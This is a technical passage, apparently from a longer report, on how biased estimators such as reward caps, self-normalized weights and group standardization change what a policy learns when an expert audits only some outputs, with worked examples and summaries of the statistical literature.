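*BR-SNIS* (Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues, 2022) produces approximately this distribution by splitting the samples into pools and carrying one sample from each pool into the next. In each round, the method calculates the self-normalized estimate for the current pool, then picks one of its samples with probability proportional to weight and adds it to the next pool of fresh samples. After several rounds, pools with a large total weight appear more often, in nearly the right proportion. The method discards the estimates from the early rounds and averages the rest. Repeating the process with the same samples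 in a different random order can recover some of the precision lost by discarding rounds.

If the weights are bounded, each round multiplies the bound on the bias by at most (2ω − 1)/(2ω + m − 2), where ω is the largest weight divided by the mean weight and m is the number of samples in each pool. If the largest weight is 10 times the mean and each pool has 20 samples, this factor is 19/38, so the bound at least halves each round.

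In a test on a mixture of two normal distributions in seven dimensions, with 16,384 samples per estimate, the method reduced the bias almost tenfold and increased the mean squared error by around 20%. When it discarded fewer rounds, the bias fell about threefold and the mean squared error rose by 10%.

They also applied it to the gradient of an importance-weighted autoencoder, which generates images from a short list of hidden numbers and normally trains on self-normalized gradients. Removing some of the bias improved the trained model: the average log-likelihood of held-out images of handwritten digits rose from −91.5 to −90.4 with 20 hidden numbers and from −92.9 to −90.1 with 50.

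In policy training, all the pools would have to come from the same policy, and therefore from one batch. A group of eight outputs is too small to split, and even 100 outputs make only five pools of 20. If the audit probabilities are known, a trainer can avoid the bias more easily by using the Horvitz–Thompson mean, which uses the same audits.

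## When the bias changes what the policy learns

The harm a bias does depends on whether it reverses the update, not just on its size. In the two-choice example, the correct update to B's logit is 0.05. A weight limit of 5 reduces it to 0.0125, which only slows training, but a cap of 5 on the rewards changes it to −0.031, which trains the policy to choose A.

If a biased expected update g changes the parameters by ηg, where η is a small step size, the expected reward changes by about η ∇J·g, where ∇J is the policy gradient. As *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026) explains, a small enough step raises the expected reward if the inner product ∇J·g is positive and lowers it if the inner product is negative. A biased update can therefore have the wrong length or a somewhat wrong direction and still improve the policy, or it can make the policy worse.

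### Errors of scale

If g = c∇J for some positive number c, training behaves as if the learning rate were c times as large. The trainer can compensate by changing the learning rate, as long as c multiplies the whole update.

The bias often rescales only part of the update, which changes what the policy learns. Many trainers, for example, add a penalty for moving far from the original model. With rewards of 0 or 1 and p = 0.05, capping the reward estimate at 5 shrinks the reward part of the update to a quarter and leaves the penalty unchanged, so the penalty is effectively four times as strong. A higher learning rate increases both parts, so it can't restore the balance. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found a similar error in two methods that their authors had described as unbiased. The code for these methods rescaled only some of the terms in the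 gradient estimate.

Putting the penalty inside the reward and then standardizing still gives the penalty the wrong weight. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that the weight is off by a factor of 1/√(t(1 − t)), where t is the probability that the policy answers the prompt correctly. The factor is 2 for a prompt the policy solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves 99% of the time, so the strength of the penalty changes as the policy improves.

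The factor c can also differ between prompts. With self-normalized weights, a group of eight outputs keeps 33.7% of its expected update at p = 0.05 and 83.2% at p = 0.2. Suppose that two prompts affect the same parameter. The prompt with the lower audit probability should push it up by 3, and the other should push it down by 2, for a total of +1. The expected update is instead

0.337 × 3 − 0.832 × 2 ≈ −0.65.

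The prompts' updates sum to the wrong direction, even though each is correct on its own. This can only happen if the prompts' gradients conflict, meaning that at least two of them have a negative inner product. Otherwise, any positively weighted sum of the gradients still improves the policy.

### Errors of direction

Write the expected update as g = ∇J + b, where b is the bias. Then

∇J·g = ‖∇J‖² + ∇J·b ≥ ‖∇J‖ (‖∇J‖ − ‖b‖),

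where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. A bias shorter than the gradient therefore always leaves the inner product positive. If it is half as long, it turns the update by at most 30 degrees. A longer bias may also be harmless, for example if it points in the same direction as the gradient.

*GradAlign* (2026) shows how standardization can change the direction of an update when rewards take more than two values. In a group of two outputs, standardization keeps only the information about which reward is larger. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between three options worth 1, 0.9 and 0. The policy gradient for the three logits is (0.122, 0.089, −0.211), but the expected standardized update is proportional to (1, 0, −1), which leaves the logit of the option worth 0.9 unchanged. The angle between the two vectors is about 25 degrees, so the policy still improves.

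In other cases, standardization barely changes the direction of the update. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studies a method that rewards each output for agreeing with the others in its group. With groups of 64, the average standardized update was within 4 degrees of the unstandardized direction in every state tested.

The inner product test applies to the change the optimizer actually makes to the parameters. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) and the biased update is (2, −1), so their inner product is 1. If the optimizer scales the first component by a quarter, the change is proportional to (0.5, −1), and the inner product becomes −0.5. An unbiased expected update would pass the test under any such rescaling, because each component would keep the correct sign.

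If the inner product is negative, larger batches make the policy move in the wrong direction more reliably. The cap of 5 makes it negative, and so does standardization in Gupta's example. Sparse audits of 0/1 rewards can't cause a reversal on a single prompt. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses standardized training with an unreliable check and finds that wrong answers become rarer whenever the check accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. With scaled audited rewards, a correct answer earns a positive reward with probability p and a wrong one never does, so this condition holds for every p above zero. A reversal requires something more, such as partial credit, a proxy reward that is sometimes wrong, or a conflict between prompts.

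### The objective behind a biased update

Some biased updates are the exact gradient of a different objective. For example, if the code transforms each reward separately, that objective is the expected effective reward. Standardization combines the rewards of a group, so we need a different argument to find its objective.

In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) solve this problem for rewards of 0 or 1. They show that several training methods increase the average of h(t) over prompts, where h is an increasing function that depends on the method.

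Their proof covers any method that multiplies each output's score by a weight that depends only on whether the output is correct and how many of the other K − 1 outputs are. Suppose that s of the others are correct, and let the weight be uₛ for a correct output and vₛ for a wrong one. The average weighted score is then (uₛ − vₛ)∇t, because the scores of correct outputs contribute ∇t and those of wrong outputs contribute −∇t. Averaging over s gives

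h′(t) = Σ (uₛ − vₛ) · P(s of the other K − 1 outputs are correct).

The slope h′(t) is the weight that a prompt's gradient receives. The table gives the function that each method approaches in large groups.

| Method | h(t) | Weight at t = 1% | Weight at t = 50% | Weight at t = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward times score (REINFORCE) | t | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average score of the correct outputs (rejection sampling) | log t | 100 | 2 | 1 |
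| Group standardization | 2 arcsin √t | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Division by the variance | log(t/(1 − t)) | 101 | 4 | 101 |

If standardization used the true mean and standard deviation instead of the group's, the expected update would be ∇t/√(t(1 − t)), the gradient of 2 arcsin √t. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives the same function. Rejection sampling divides by the number of correct outputs, so it is a self-normalized estimator.

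Small groups make the weights much less extreme. With eight outputs and a 1% success rate, the exact formula gives a weight of 7.7 instead of 100 for rejection sampling, and 2.6 instead of 10 for standardization.

### Updates with no objective

An update may also fail to be the gradient of any function. Suppose that U is the gradient of a smooth function F, so that its components are U₁ = ∂F/∂θ₁, U₂ = ∂F/∂θ₂ and so on. The order of differentiation doesn't affect the second derivatives of F, so

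∂U₁/∂θ₂ = ∂U₂/∂θ₁,

and likewise for every other pair of parameters. If any pair violates this equation at some point, U is not the gradient of any function near that point.

Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, apply this test to a common update with a different source of bias. In tasks with several steps, trainers often multiply a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The correct policy gradient also multiplies the contribution of the decision at step k by γᵏ, but most code omits this second factor. All eight algorithms that Nota and Thomas reviewed in a popular software library omitted it, and only one of the eight original papers mentioned the omission.

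The counterexample has two decisions. The agent continues past the first with probability σ₁ and then earns a reward of 1 at the second with probability σ₂, where each probability depends on its own parameter. The discounted objective is γσ₁σ₂, and its gradient is (γσ₁′σ₂, γσ₁σ₂′). Omitting the discount factor γ for the second decision changes the update to (γσ₁′σ₂, σ₁σ₂′). The cross derivatives are then γσ₁′σ₂′ and σ₁′σ₂′, which differ for every γ below 1 and every setting of the parameters.

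In another of their examples, the omission leads to the worst possible policy. One parameter controls two decisions, and γ is zero. The better action earns 1 instead of −1 at the first decision. At the second, it earns −2 instead of 2, but is followed by a reward of 100 instead of −100. The correct discounted gradient includes only the immediate reward of the first decision, so it favours the better action. The common update includes the immediate rewards of both decisions, so it always favours the worse action.

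The same test shows that Davis and Recht's result doesn't extend to rewards with three different values. For a policy that chooses between three options with probabilities π₁, π₂ and π₃, from best to worst, the expected standardized update in groups of two is proportional to

U₁ = π₁(1 − π₁), U₂ = π₂(π₃ − π₁), U₃ = −π₃(1 − π₃).

The derivatives ∂U₁/∂θ₂ and ∂U₂/∂θ₁ differ by 2π₁π₂π₃, which is never zero.

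Audits can create this situation. In the arithmetic puzzles of Li and colleagues, a policy chooses between a correct answer, a false pass and a failure. Without audits, these outcomes receive only two different rewards, so the policy's standardized update is a gradient. Independent audits with the correction form add a third reward, for caught false passes. In groups of two, the derivatives then differ by 2pπ₁π₂π₃.

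As Nota and Thomas point out, an update can increase an objective without being its gradient. With three fixed rewards, the update above always raises the logit of the best option and lowers that of the worst. Methods without the second discount factor have also worked well in practice.

### Where training settles

Near an optimum, the gradient approaches zero, so a bias of fixed length eventually exceeds it. For example, let J(θ) = −θ²/2, which has its maximum at θ = 0. The gradient is −θ. With a constant bias b > 0, each step is

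θ ← θ + η(b − θ).

The biased update is the exact gradient of −(θ − b)²/2. For a step size η between 0 and 1, each step multiplies the distance between θ and b by 1 − η, so θ converges to b, where the reward is −b²/2 instead of 0. A smaller η only slows the convergence. Between 0 and b, the bias is larger in magnitude than the true gradient, so every step moves θ away from the true optimum at 0.

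Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, analyse the general case. They assume that the bias satisfies

‖b‖² ≤ m‖∇J‖² + ζ²,

where m is below 1. The first term allows for a bias that shrinks with the gradient, and ζ² for one that doesn't. After T sufficiently small steps of size η, the average squared length of the gradient is at most

(2F/(ηT) + ηLσ² + ζ²)/(1 − m).

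Here F is the initial shortfall from the best possible reward, L limits how quickly the gradient changes, and σ² measures the noise. More steps reduce the first term, and smaller steps or larger batches reduce the second. The last term, ζ²/(1 − m), is an error floor that none of these changes lowers. The example with θ reaches this floor, because m = 0, ζ = b and the gradient at θ = b is −b.

If ζ is zero, there is no floor, and training still reaches a point where the gradient is zero. But it needs 1/(1 − m) times as many steps, or 1/(1 − m)² times as many if noise dominates. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues, 2023) compares the assumptions that different papers make about the bias and proves convergence under a weaker one.

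These bounds limit the gradient but not the lost reward. Ajalloeian and Stich give an example in which the loss is |x| for x above 1, and the bias changes its slope there from 1 to −1. Gradient descent from any starting point above 1 then moves away from the minimum forever. Ajalloeian and Stich can bound the lost reward only under a further condition that rules out regions where the reward is poor but the gradient is small.

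In the two-choice example, the gradient and the capped update are both proportional to the product of the two choices' probabilities. They approach zero together, and so does the bias, but their ratio stays fixed. With a cap of 13, the update is an eighth of the gradient, so training still ends at B. With a cap of 5, it is −0.625 times the gradient, so training ends at A.

A floor appears when prompts share parameters, because their gradients can cancel at the optimum without being zero. Suppose that one prompt's expected reward is −(θ − 1)²/2 and another's is −(θ + 1)²/2. The best compromise is θ = 0. If the expert audits the first prompt with p = 0.05 and the second with p = 0.2, self-normalized groups of eight multiply their gradients by 0.337 and 0.832. Training then settles at

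(0.337 − 0.832)/(0.337 + 0.832) ≈ −0.42,

closer to what suits the prompt with more audits. Averaging more groups of eight doesn't change this result.

Surendran, Fermanian and colleagues (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation*, extend the theory to optimizers that adjust their step sizes automatically. A constant bias again leaves a permanent error, but a bias that shrinks during training may do no harm. In their test on a least-squares problem, a bias proportional to n^(−1/4) at step n left the convergence rate the same as with no bias. For estimators whose bias is inversely proportional to the number of samples, they suggest using more samples in later steps. This would reduce the bias of a self-normalized average over a whole batch, but not the bias from capping individual rewards.

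### When the trainer wants a different objective

A trainer may use standardization or a reward cap in order to change the objective. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other h(t) to t, but they explain why the choice may matter little. For a single prompt, every increasing h has the same optimum. Even with many prompts, a flexible enough policy maximizes all of these objectives by always answering correctly.

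This argument supports the full-audit update, whose objective doesn't depend on the audits. Under sparse audits, each output earns a positive reward with probability pt instead of t. Repeating Davis and Recht's proof with these rewards shows that the expected update is the gradient of h(pt). For standardization in large groups, the objective changes from 2 arcsin √t to 2 arcsin √(pt). When p is small, this new objective is nearly proportional to √t. The table gives the resulting weights on prompts.

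| Success rate | Large groups, full audit | Large groups, p = 0.05 | Groups of eight, full audit | Groups of eight, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.05 | 2.24 | 2.61 | 0.132 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.32 | 1.86 | 0.128 |
| 99% | 10.05 | 0.23 | 2.61 | 0.124 |

In large groups, a full audit gives equal weight to prompts with success rates of 1% and 99%, but sparse audits give the harder prompt almost ten times as much weight as the easier one. In groups of eight, sparse audits make all the weights nearly equal, because these groups rarely contain more than one audited success and a single success always gets the same standardized advantage. The expected update then points in nearly the same direction as the policy gradient, but a trainer who chose standardization may have wanted its weighting.

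A trainer who wants particular prompt weights can set them directly. With 0/1 rewards, the code has to apply these weights after standardizing, because standardizing would cancel weights applied earlier (*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, 2026).

With partial credit, changing p can change the best policy as well as the weights, as it does in the two-choice example with a cap of 5. At p = 0.05, that cap acts like a limit of 0.25 on true rewards. A trainer might have good reasons to set such a limit, but would then want it to be the same at every audit rate.

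## Trading bias against variance

An unbiased update is correct on average over all possible batches, but each training step uses only one. If single batches give estimates far from the target, an estimate with a small bias and much less noise can be closer to the target. This is the usual argument for clipping rewards and self-normalizing weights.

### The error of one update

Mean squared error combines bias and noise in one number. Let T be an estimate of μ, and write T − μ as (T − E[T]) + (E[T] − μ). Squaring the sum produces a cross term with mean zero, so

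E[(T − μ)²] = Var(T) + (E[T] − μ)².

In the two-choice example with p = 0.05, the correct update to B's logit is 0.05. The unbiased update from a single output has a variance of about 1.47. Capping scaled rewards at 5 reduces the variance to 0.23 but moves the mean to −0.031, so the squared bias is 0.0066. Averaging over n outputs divides both variances by n and leaves the bias unchanged. The cap therefore gives the smaller error as long as

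1.4725/n > 0.2334/n + 0.0066,

which is true up to about 188 outputs, or some nine audits.

| Outputs | Expected audits | Error, unbiased | Error, capped at 5 | Error, no update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.0736 | 0.0183 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.0147 | 0.0089 | 0.0025 |
| 188 | 9.4 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.0025 |
| 600 | 30 | 0.0025 | 0.0070 | 0.0025 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.0007 | 0.0067 | 0.0025 |

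The capped update is in the wrong direction on average in every row, including those where its error is smaller. With 200 outputs, the two updates have almost equal errors, but the unbiased update raises B's logit in about 70% of batches and the capped update does so in about 13%.

The last column shows the error when the trainer leaves the policy unchanged. That error is 0.05² = 0.0025, which is smaller than the capped update's error at any batch size and smaller than the unbiased update's error for batches of fewer than 589 outputs. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) describes the same extreme for clipped averages in general, where the estimate is always zero if the limit is zero and has no bias if the limit is infinite. In the two-choice example, a trainer who chose the cap to minimize mean squared error would set it to zero for any batch of fewer than about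 520 outputs, and the policy would not change.

A change to the update can also lower mean squared error without making any real difference. Multiplying the unbiased update by n/(n + 589) minimizes its error. With n = 188 outputs, the factor is 0.24 and the error falls from 0.0078 to 0.0019, but the scaling is equivalent to lowering the learning rate. Mean squared error alone therefore isn't enough to decide whether to accept a bias.

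### The best limit for one reward

The best clipping limit has a simple formula if all n outputs are worth the same positive amount r and the trainer wants to estimate their mean. With a limit L no higher than r/p, each output gets L with probability p and zero otherwise. The mean squared error is

(r − pL)² + p(1 − p)L²/n.

Setting the derivative with respect to L to zero gives r − pL = (1 − p)L/n, and so

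L = r/(p + (1 − p)/n).

For a single output, the best limit is r, which means recording the true reward of an audited output without dividing by p. For r = 1 and p = 0.05, the best limit rises to 10.3 with 20 outputs, 16.8 with 100 and 19.8 with 2,000. As the number of outputs grows, the best limit approaches r/p = 20, at which nothing is clipped. A limit of 5 is best for about six outputs, of which the expert audits about 0.3 on average.

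If m = np is the expected number of audits, the best clipping limit multiplies both the mean estimate and the mean squared error by m/(m + 1 − p). The mean squared error falls by 49% with one expected audit, 9% with ten, and 1% with a hundred. Clipping therefore helps little once a batch contains a few dozen audits.

The formula also implies that one cap can't suit outputs with different rewards. With 100 outputs, the best cap L would be about 5 for rewards of 0.3 and 16.8 for rewards of 1. The ratio L/r is the same in both cases, so capping the weight 1/p instead would treat the outputs equally. If the audit probability p is constant, however, capping the weight only rescales the update.

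### A limit that grows with the sample

*Truncated Importance Sampling* (Ionides, 2008) analyses replacing each importance weight w with min(w, τ), where the limit τ rises with the number of samples n. If τ grows without bound, the part removed by truncation goes to zero, and so does the bias. The variance is at most τ/n times the mean square of the quantity of interest, so it goes to zero if τ grows more slowly than n. When both conditions hold, the estimate's mean squared error goes to zero, even if the untruncated estimate has infinite variance.

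The best growth rate for the truncation limit τ depends on how common very large weights are. Suppose the density of weights near a large value z falls like 1/z^(α+2), so a smaller α means a heavier tail. The bias then falls like 1/τ^α. If α is below 1, the untruncated estimate has infinite variance, and the best limit grows like n^(1/(1+α)). With α = 1/2, this is n^(2/3), and the mean squared error falls like n^(−2/3). If α is above 1, the untruncated estimate's mean squared error already falls like 1/n, and truncation reduces it only by a higher-order term.

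Heavier tails call for a higher limit because cutting off a heavy tail removes more of the mean. A limit of √n is a good general choice because it keeps the 1/n rate whenever α is above 1, while a limit of n^(1/4) can lose it. In a test that sampled from a normal distribution narrower than the normal target, bias eventually dominated with a limit of n^(1/4), while a limit of n^(3/4) reduced the variance too little.

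Audit weights never exceed 1/p, so a limit that grows with the number of outputs eventually stops clipping them. If the trainer in the two-choice example capped rewards at √n for n outputs, the expected update would have the wrong sign with fewer than 144 outputs and would be unbiased with 400 or more.

Ionides also considers truncating the product of weight and value, which corresponds to capping a scaled reward, but prefers to truncate only the weight, because truncating the product removes extreme values that contribute disproportionately to the mean. The scaled reward of 20 for a successful B is one such value.

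The limit can also be chosen from the data. For each candidate limit, Ionides estimates the bias from the average amount the limit removes, squares it, subtracts an allowance for noise, and adds the estimated variance, then picks the limit with the smallest total. In the examples, this performed about as well as √n. The rule has little data to use when audits are sparse. In the two-choice example, 78% of batches of 20 outputs contain no audited success of B, so those batches provide no information about how much bias a low limit would add.

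*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the largest weights using a distribution fitted to the upper tail of the weights, and reports better results than existing ways of stabilizing weights. If every output has the same audit probability, all the nonzero weights are equal, so there is no tail to smooth.

### Bias over many steps

Training adds up many updates, and bias and noise add up at different speeds. Suppose a trainer takes T steps, so small that the policy barely changes. Each step's update has bias b and variance σ², and the step size is η. If the batches are independent, the accumulated bias is ηTb, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of ησ√T. The two are equal in size when

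T = σ²/b².

For the cap of 5 and one output per step, this is 0.2334/0.0066, or about 35 steps. Larger batches need fewer steps but the same 35 outputs in total, and those outputs include fewer than two audits on average. For the self-normalized mean with unequal audit probabilities and 100 outputs per step, bias equals noise after about 30 steps.

The limit of 188 outputs found above therefore applies to the total number of outputs the trainer uses while the policy stays roughly the same. With batches of 20, the cap loses its advantage by the tenth step. For the same reason, setting the cap to the square root of the batch size doesn't work: with 20 outputs per step, the cap stays at about 4.5, and the expected update has the wrong sign at every step. If the cap were instead the square root of the total number of outputs, it would reach 20 at the twentieth step and remove nothing after that.

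When the policy does move, later steps partly correct earlier noise. In the earlier example with expected reward −θ²/2 and a constant bias b, noise of variance σ² in each update leaves θ fluctuating around b with variance ησ²/(2 − η). A smaller step size reduces this variance but leaves the mean at b.

### Basu's elephant

The best-known objection to unbiasedness comes from survey sampling. In *The Circus Example*, Basu (1971) imagines a circus owner who wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants but will weigh only one. Three years ago, an elephant called Sambo had the average weight of the herd, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this estimate is biased. They agree to choose the elephant at random, with probability 99/100 for Sambo and 1/4,900 for each of the other 49.

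The lottery picks Sambo. The statistician has to divide Sambo's weight by 99/100, so the estimate for the whole herd is barely more than the weight of one elephant. The statistician loses the job after telling the owner that picking Jumbo, the biggest elephant, would have given an estimate of 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

Suppose every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, so the herd weighs 200 tonnes and the owner's estimate is always right. The unbiased estimate is 4.04 tonnes with probability 0.99 and 19,600 tonnes with probability 0.01. Its average is 200 tonnes, but, as *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) points out, it is far from the true total in every possible sample.

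Datta and Polson (2022), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, describe the reply of Hájek, after whom survey statisticians named the self-normalized estimator. Hájek recommended combining the Horvitz–Thompson estimator with a ratio. If Aₖ is the old weight of elephant k, Yₖ its present weight and pₖ its selection probability, the estimate is

(total of all old weights) × Σ(Yₖ/pₖ) / Σ(Aₖ/pₖ),

where the sums cover the elephants in the sample. With only one elephant, its selection probability cancels. If each elephant has grown from 4 to 4.1 tonnes, the estimate is 200 × 4.1/4 = 205 tonnes, which is correct for any choice of elephant. It would be biased if the elephants had grown by different proportions. Setting every Aₖ to 1 gives the self-normalized estimator multiplied by the size of the herd.

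The correction form also uses the old weights, but it stays unbiased. It takes the old total of 200 tonnes and adds the chosen elephant's growth divided by its selection probability. This gives 200.1 tonnes for Sambo and 200 + 4,900 × 0.1 = 690 tonnes for any other elephant, so the estimate is close to the truth 99% of the time and far too high the other 1%. Good side information therefore removes much of the noise, but dividing by a selection probability of 1/4,900 turns even a small prediction error into a large error in the estimate.

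Like the statistician's estimate, a scaled audited reward is far from the true value on any single draw, since an output worth 1 gets either 0 or 20. But the circus owner acts on one draw, while a trainer combines many. Even for the elephants, the average of 95 independent draws would have a standard error about equal to the herd's total weight, and more draws would reduce it further.

Datta and Polson also cite a survey textbook that recommends the self-normalized estimator, for its lower variance, when large values have small selection probabilities. This often happens with audits. An expert who mostly audits suspicious outputs is unlikely to select honest successes, so their scaled rewards are large and rare.

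### Learning from logged data

Companies often want to train a new policy on records of an old policy's actions and their results, such as which advertisement it showed and whether the user clicked. Importance weights, the ratios of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, make the estimate of the new policy's reward unbiased. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) shows that choosing the policy with the highest estimated reward can still fail badly.

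One example has k possible inputs and k possible outputs. The output that matches the input earns a reward of 2, and any other output earns 1. The old policy chose outputs at random, each with probability 1/k. If no input appears twice in the log, a new policy can always repeat the logged output. Every record then has a weight of k, so the new policy's estimated reward is at least k. With 1,000 possible outputs, the estimate is at least 1,000, though no policy can earn more than 2.

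Swaminathan and Joachims call this propensity overfitting. The estimate is unbiased for any policy chosen in advance, but the search picks the policy with the highest estimate. The maximum is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the selected estimate is too high on average.

Subtracting 2 from every reward doesn't help. The best policy then has a true value of 0, but the estimate is also 0 for any policy that avoids all the logged outputs. The self-normalized estimate removes the incentive to inflate the weights, because it can't exceed the largest logged reward. For the policy that copies the log, it equals the average logged reward, which is only slightly above 1. In tests on several classification problems, the self-normalized method consistently did better than the unbiased one.

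This result applies only partly to audits, because the policy can't change the audit weight 1/p. If the trainer uses a fresh batch for every update, the policy has no fixed log to overfit, but if it reuses a batch, the ratios of new to old probability can grow, and the policy can raise its estimated reward just by making audited outputs more likely.

Metelli and colleagues find that self-normalization isn't enough for a flexible policy. Directly maximizing the reward estimate, with or without self-normalization, usually fails because the policy that maximizes it puts as much probability as possible on the single sample with the highest reward. They instead maximize a lower bound on the true reward, which is the estimate minus a penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from the old one.

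More recent theory weakens the case for self-normalizing to reduce noise. Jeunen (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, compares it with an estimate that uses a baseline β:

β + (1/n) Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − β).

The estimate with baseline β is unbiased for any β fixed in advance. In large samples, self-normalization has the same variance as this estimate with β set to the true mean reward. The variance is lowest at β* = Cov(w, wr)/Var(w), which usually differs from the mean reward, so the estimate with β* usually has lower mean squared error than self-normalization.

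For audits, this estimate is the correction form with the same cheap reward β for every output. If the audit probability is constant, the best baseline β* is the mean reward, and self-normalization has no disadvantage in large samples. Suppose instead that half the outputs are worth 0 and are audited with probability 0.5, and the other half are worth 1 and are audited with probability 0.1. The variance over the lottery is 4.5/n for the Horvitz–Thompson mean and about 1.25/n for the self-normalized mean. The estimate with the best baseline, β* = 0.9, is unbiased and has variance 0.45/n.

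The trainer has to estimate β* from data. Estimating it on the same batch it is applied to brings back a bias of order 1/n. Jeunen avoids this by estimating β* on one part of the data and applying it to the rest, but still considers self-normalization a convenient default for very small samples. The theorems concern the evaluation of a fixed policy, so they don't establish which estimate trains a better policy.

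### When noise averages out

For training, a better criterion than mean squared error is how much reward a step gains. Let g be the random update and let C limit how quickly the gradient changes. A step ηg then raises the expected reward by at least

η ∇J·g − ½Cη²‖g‖².

Bias affects the first term, which is proportional to η. Noise adds to the average of the second, which is proportional to η², so small steps make noise cheap but don't make a wrong direction any better. If ∇J·E[g] is positive, averaging over batches and choosing the best η guarantees an expected gain of

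(∇J·E[g])² / (2C E[‖g‖²]).

Multiplying g by a constant leaves this gain unchanged, so a lower learning rate no longer counts as an improvement.

In the two-choice example, the unbiased update from n outputs achieves n/(n + 589) of the gain that a noise-free update would guarantee, or 25% with 200 outputs. Subtracting a fixed baseline of 0.4 from the true reward before dividing by p leaves the expected update at 0.05 but reduces the variance from 1.47 to 0.67. This raises the fraction to n/(n + 269), or 43% with 200 outputs.

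Clipping can improve on this. With the baseline, an audited A gets −2, a successful B gets 12 and a failed B gets −8. Clipping these values to [−2, 2] halves the expected update, to 0.025, but reduces the variance to 0.049. With n outputs, the fraction becomes n/(n + 79), or 72% for 200 outputs. The bias is worth accepting here because it changes only the scale of the expected update, while clipping removes most of the noise.

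That result depends on the rewards. Suppose B succeeds 35% of the time instead of 50%, so its average reward is 0.35, still higher than A's. With the baseline at the new mean of 0.325, the same limits change the expected update from +0.0125 to −0.00125. The trainer would need to know how often B succeeds to tell the two cases apart, and few audits provide that information.

The case for unbiased updates also depends on the optimizer taking steps small enough for the noise to average out. Suppose a trainer updates the two-choice policy after each output, with a step size of 1 and no baseline. If the expert audits an A, its scaled reward of 6 raises A's logit by 3 and lowers B's by 3. The probability of B falls from 50% to 0.25%, and an audited success of B then occurs about once in 16,000 outputs. If an audited success of B comes first, it has the opposite effect. Since the first audit with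 a positive reward is twice as likely to be an A, the policy gets stuck on the worse choice about two times in three, although every update is unbiased. With a step size of 0.01, the same audited A lowers the probability of B only to 48.5%.

An optimizer that uses only the sign of each batch's update causes a similar problem. In batches of 20 outputs, the unbiased update lowers B's logit 31% of the time and raises it 22% of the time. The average update is still positive because the increases are larger, but the optimizer ignores their size and moves toward A. With 200 outputs per batch, the sign is right about 70% of the time, and the same optimizer moves toward B. Such problems may partly explain why an unbiased correction has performed worse than a biased one in some training runs.

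## Nonlinear quantities that can be estimated without bias

If a nonlinear step biases the update, a trainer might keep the step and try to correct the bias. This is easy for some quantities and impossible for others, depending on whether the trainer wants a function of an unknown average or a function of rewards that an audit would reveal.

### The limit for a fixed number of observations

Suppose a trainer makes n independent yes-or-no observations, each with the same unknown probability q of a yes. For example, an expert might audit n outputs for one prompt, so that q is the policy's success rate. An estimator assigns a number to each possible sequence of answers. A sequence with k yeses has probability qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so the estimator's mean is a sum of fixed multiples of such terms, which is a polynomial in q of degree at most n. *V-ECE* (2026), which credits the result to Halmos (1946),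 adds that the mean of a randomized estimator is just an average of such polynomials.

A function of q that isn't a polynomial therefore has no unbiased estimator, whatever the value of n. This rules out several functions that training code uses. Suppose that a polynomial P(q) matched one of them over some range of q:

- If P(q) = 1/q, then qP(q) − 1 is zero over the whole range. A polynomial with infinitely many zeros is zero everywhere, but this one is −1 at q = 0.
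- If P(q) = √q, then P(q)² = q. The square of a polynomial has even degree, but q has degree 1.
- If P(q) = log q, then the slope of P is 1/q, which the first case rules out.
- If P(q) = min(q, c), then P(q) = q below c. P must then equal q everywhere, which is wrong above c.

Knowing that q lies between 0.2 and 0.8 doesn't make an unbiased estimate possible, except that a cap outside that range is harmless. The standard deviation of 0/1 rewards, √(q(1 − q)), also has no unbiased estimator, because q(1 − q) is not the square of a polynomial. So when El Mansouri and colleagues took the square root of an unbiased variance estimate for their denominator, no formula could have removed the resulting bias.

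Conversely, every polynomial of degree at most n does have an unbiased estimator. *Proper losses for discrete generative models* (2022) gives the one with the lowest variance for a power qᵏ. With s yeses among n observations, it is

s(s − 1)…(s − k + 1) / (n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1)).

With 3 yeses in 10, the estimate of q² is 6/90 ≈ 0.067, while squaring the observed rate gives 0.09.

The theorem also limits how a training method can weight prompts. In Davis and Recht's formula, a prompt's weight is a polynomial of degree at most K − 1 in its success rate t. The intended weight in rejection sampling is 1/t, which equals the infinite sum 1 + (1 − t) + (1 − t)² + …, but a group of eight samples (K = 8) gives only the first eight terms. A prompt with a 1% success rate therefore gets a weight of about 7.7 instead of 100.

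### Products and pairs

The square of a single scaled audited reward has mean r²/p, which is twenty times too large at p = 0.05. If the expert holds two independent lotteries for the output, with indicators Z and Z′, then the product (Zr/p)(Z′r/p) has mean r².

The trainer can estimate the square of a batch's mean reward by multiplying the scaled rewards of each pair of different outputs and averaging the products. For 20 outputs each worth 1 and p = 0.05, squaring the batch average gave 1.95 on average instead of 1, because the square includes each scaled reward multiplied by itself. Without those terms, the estimate averages exactly 1 if the audits are independent.

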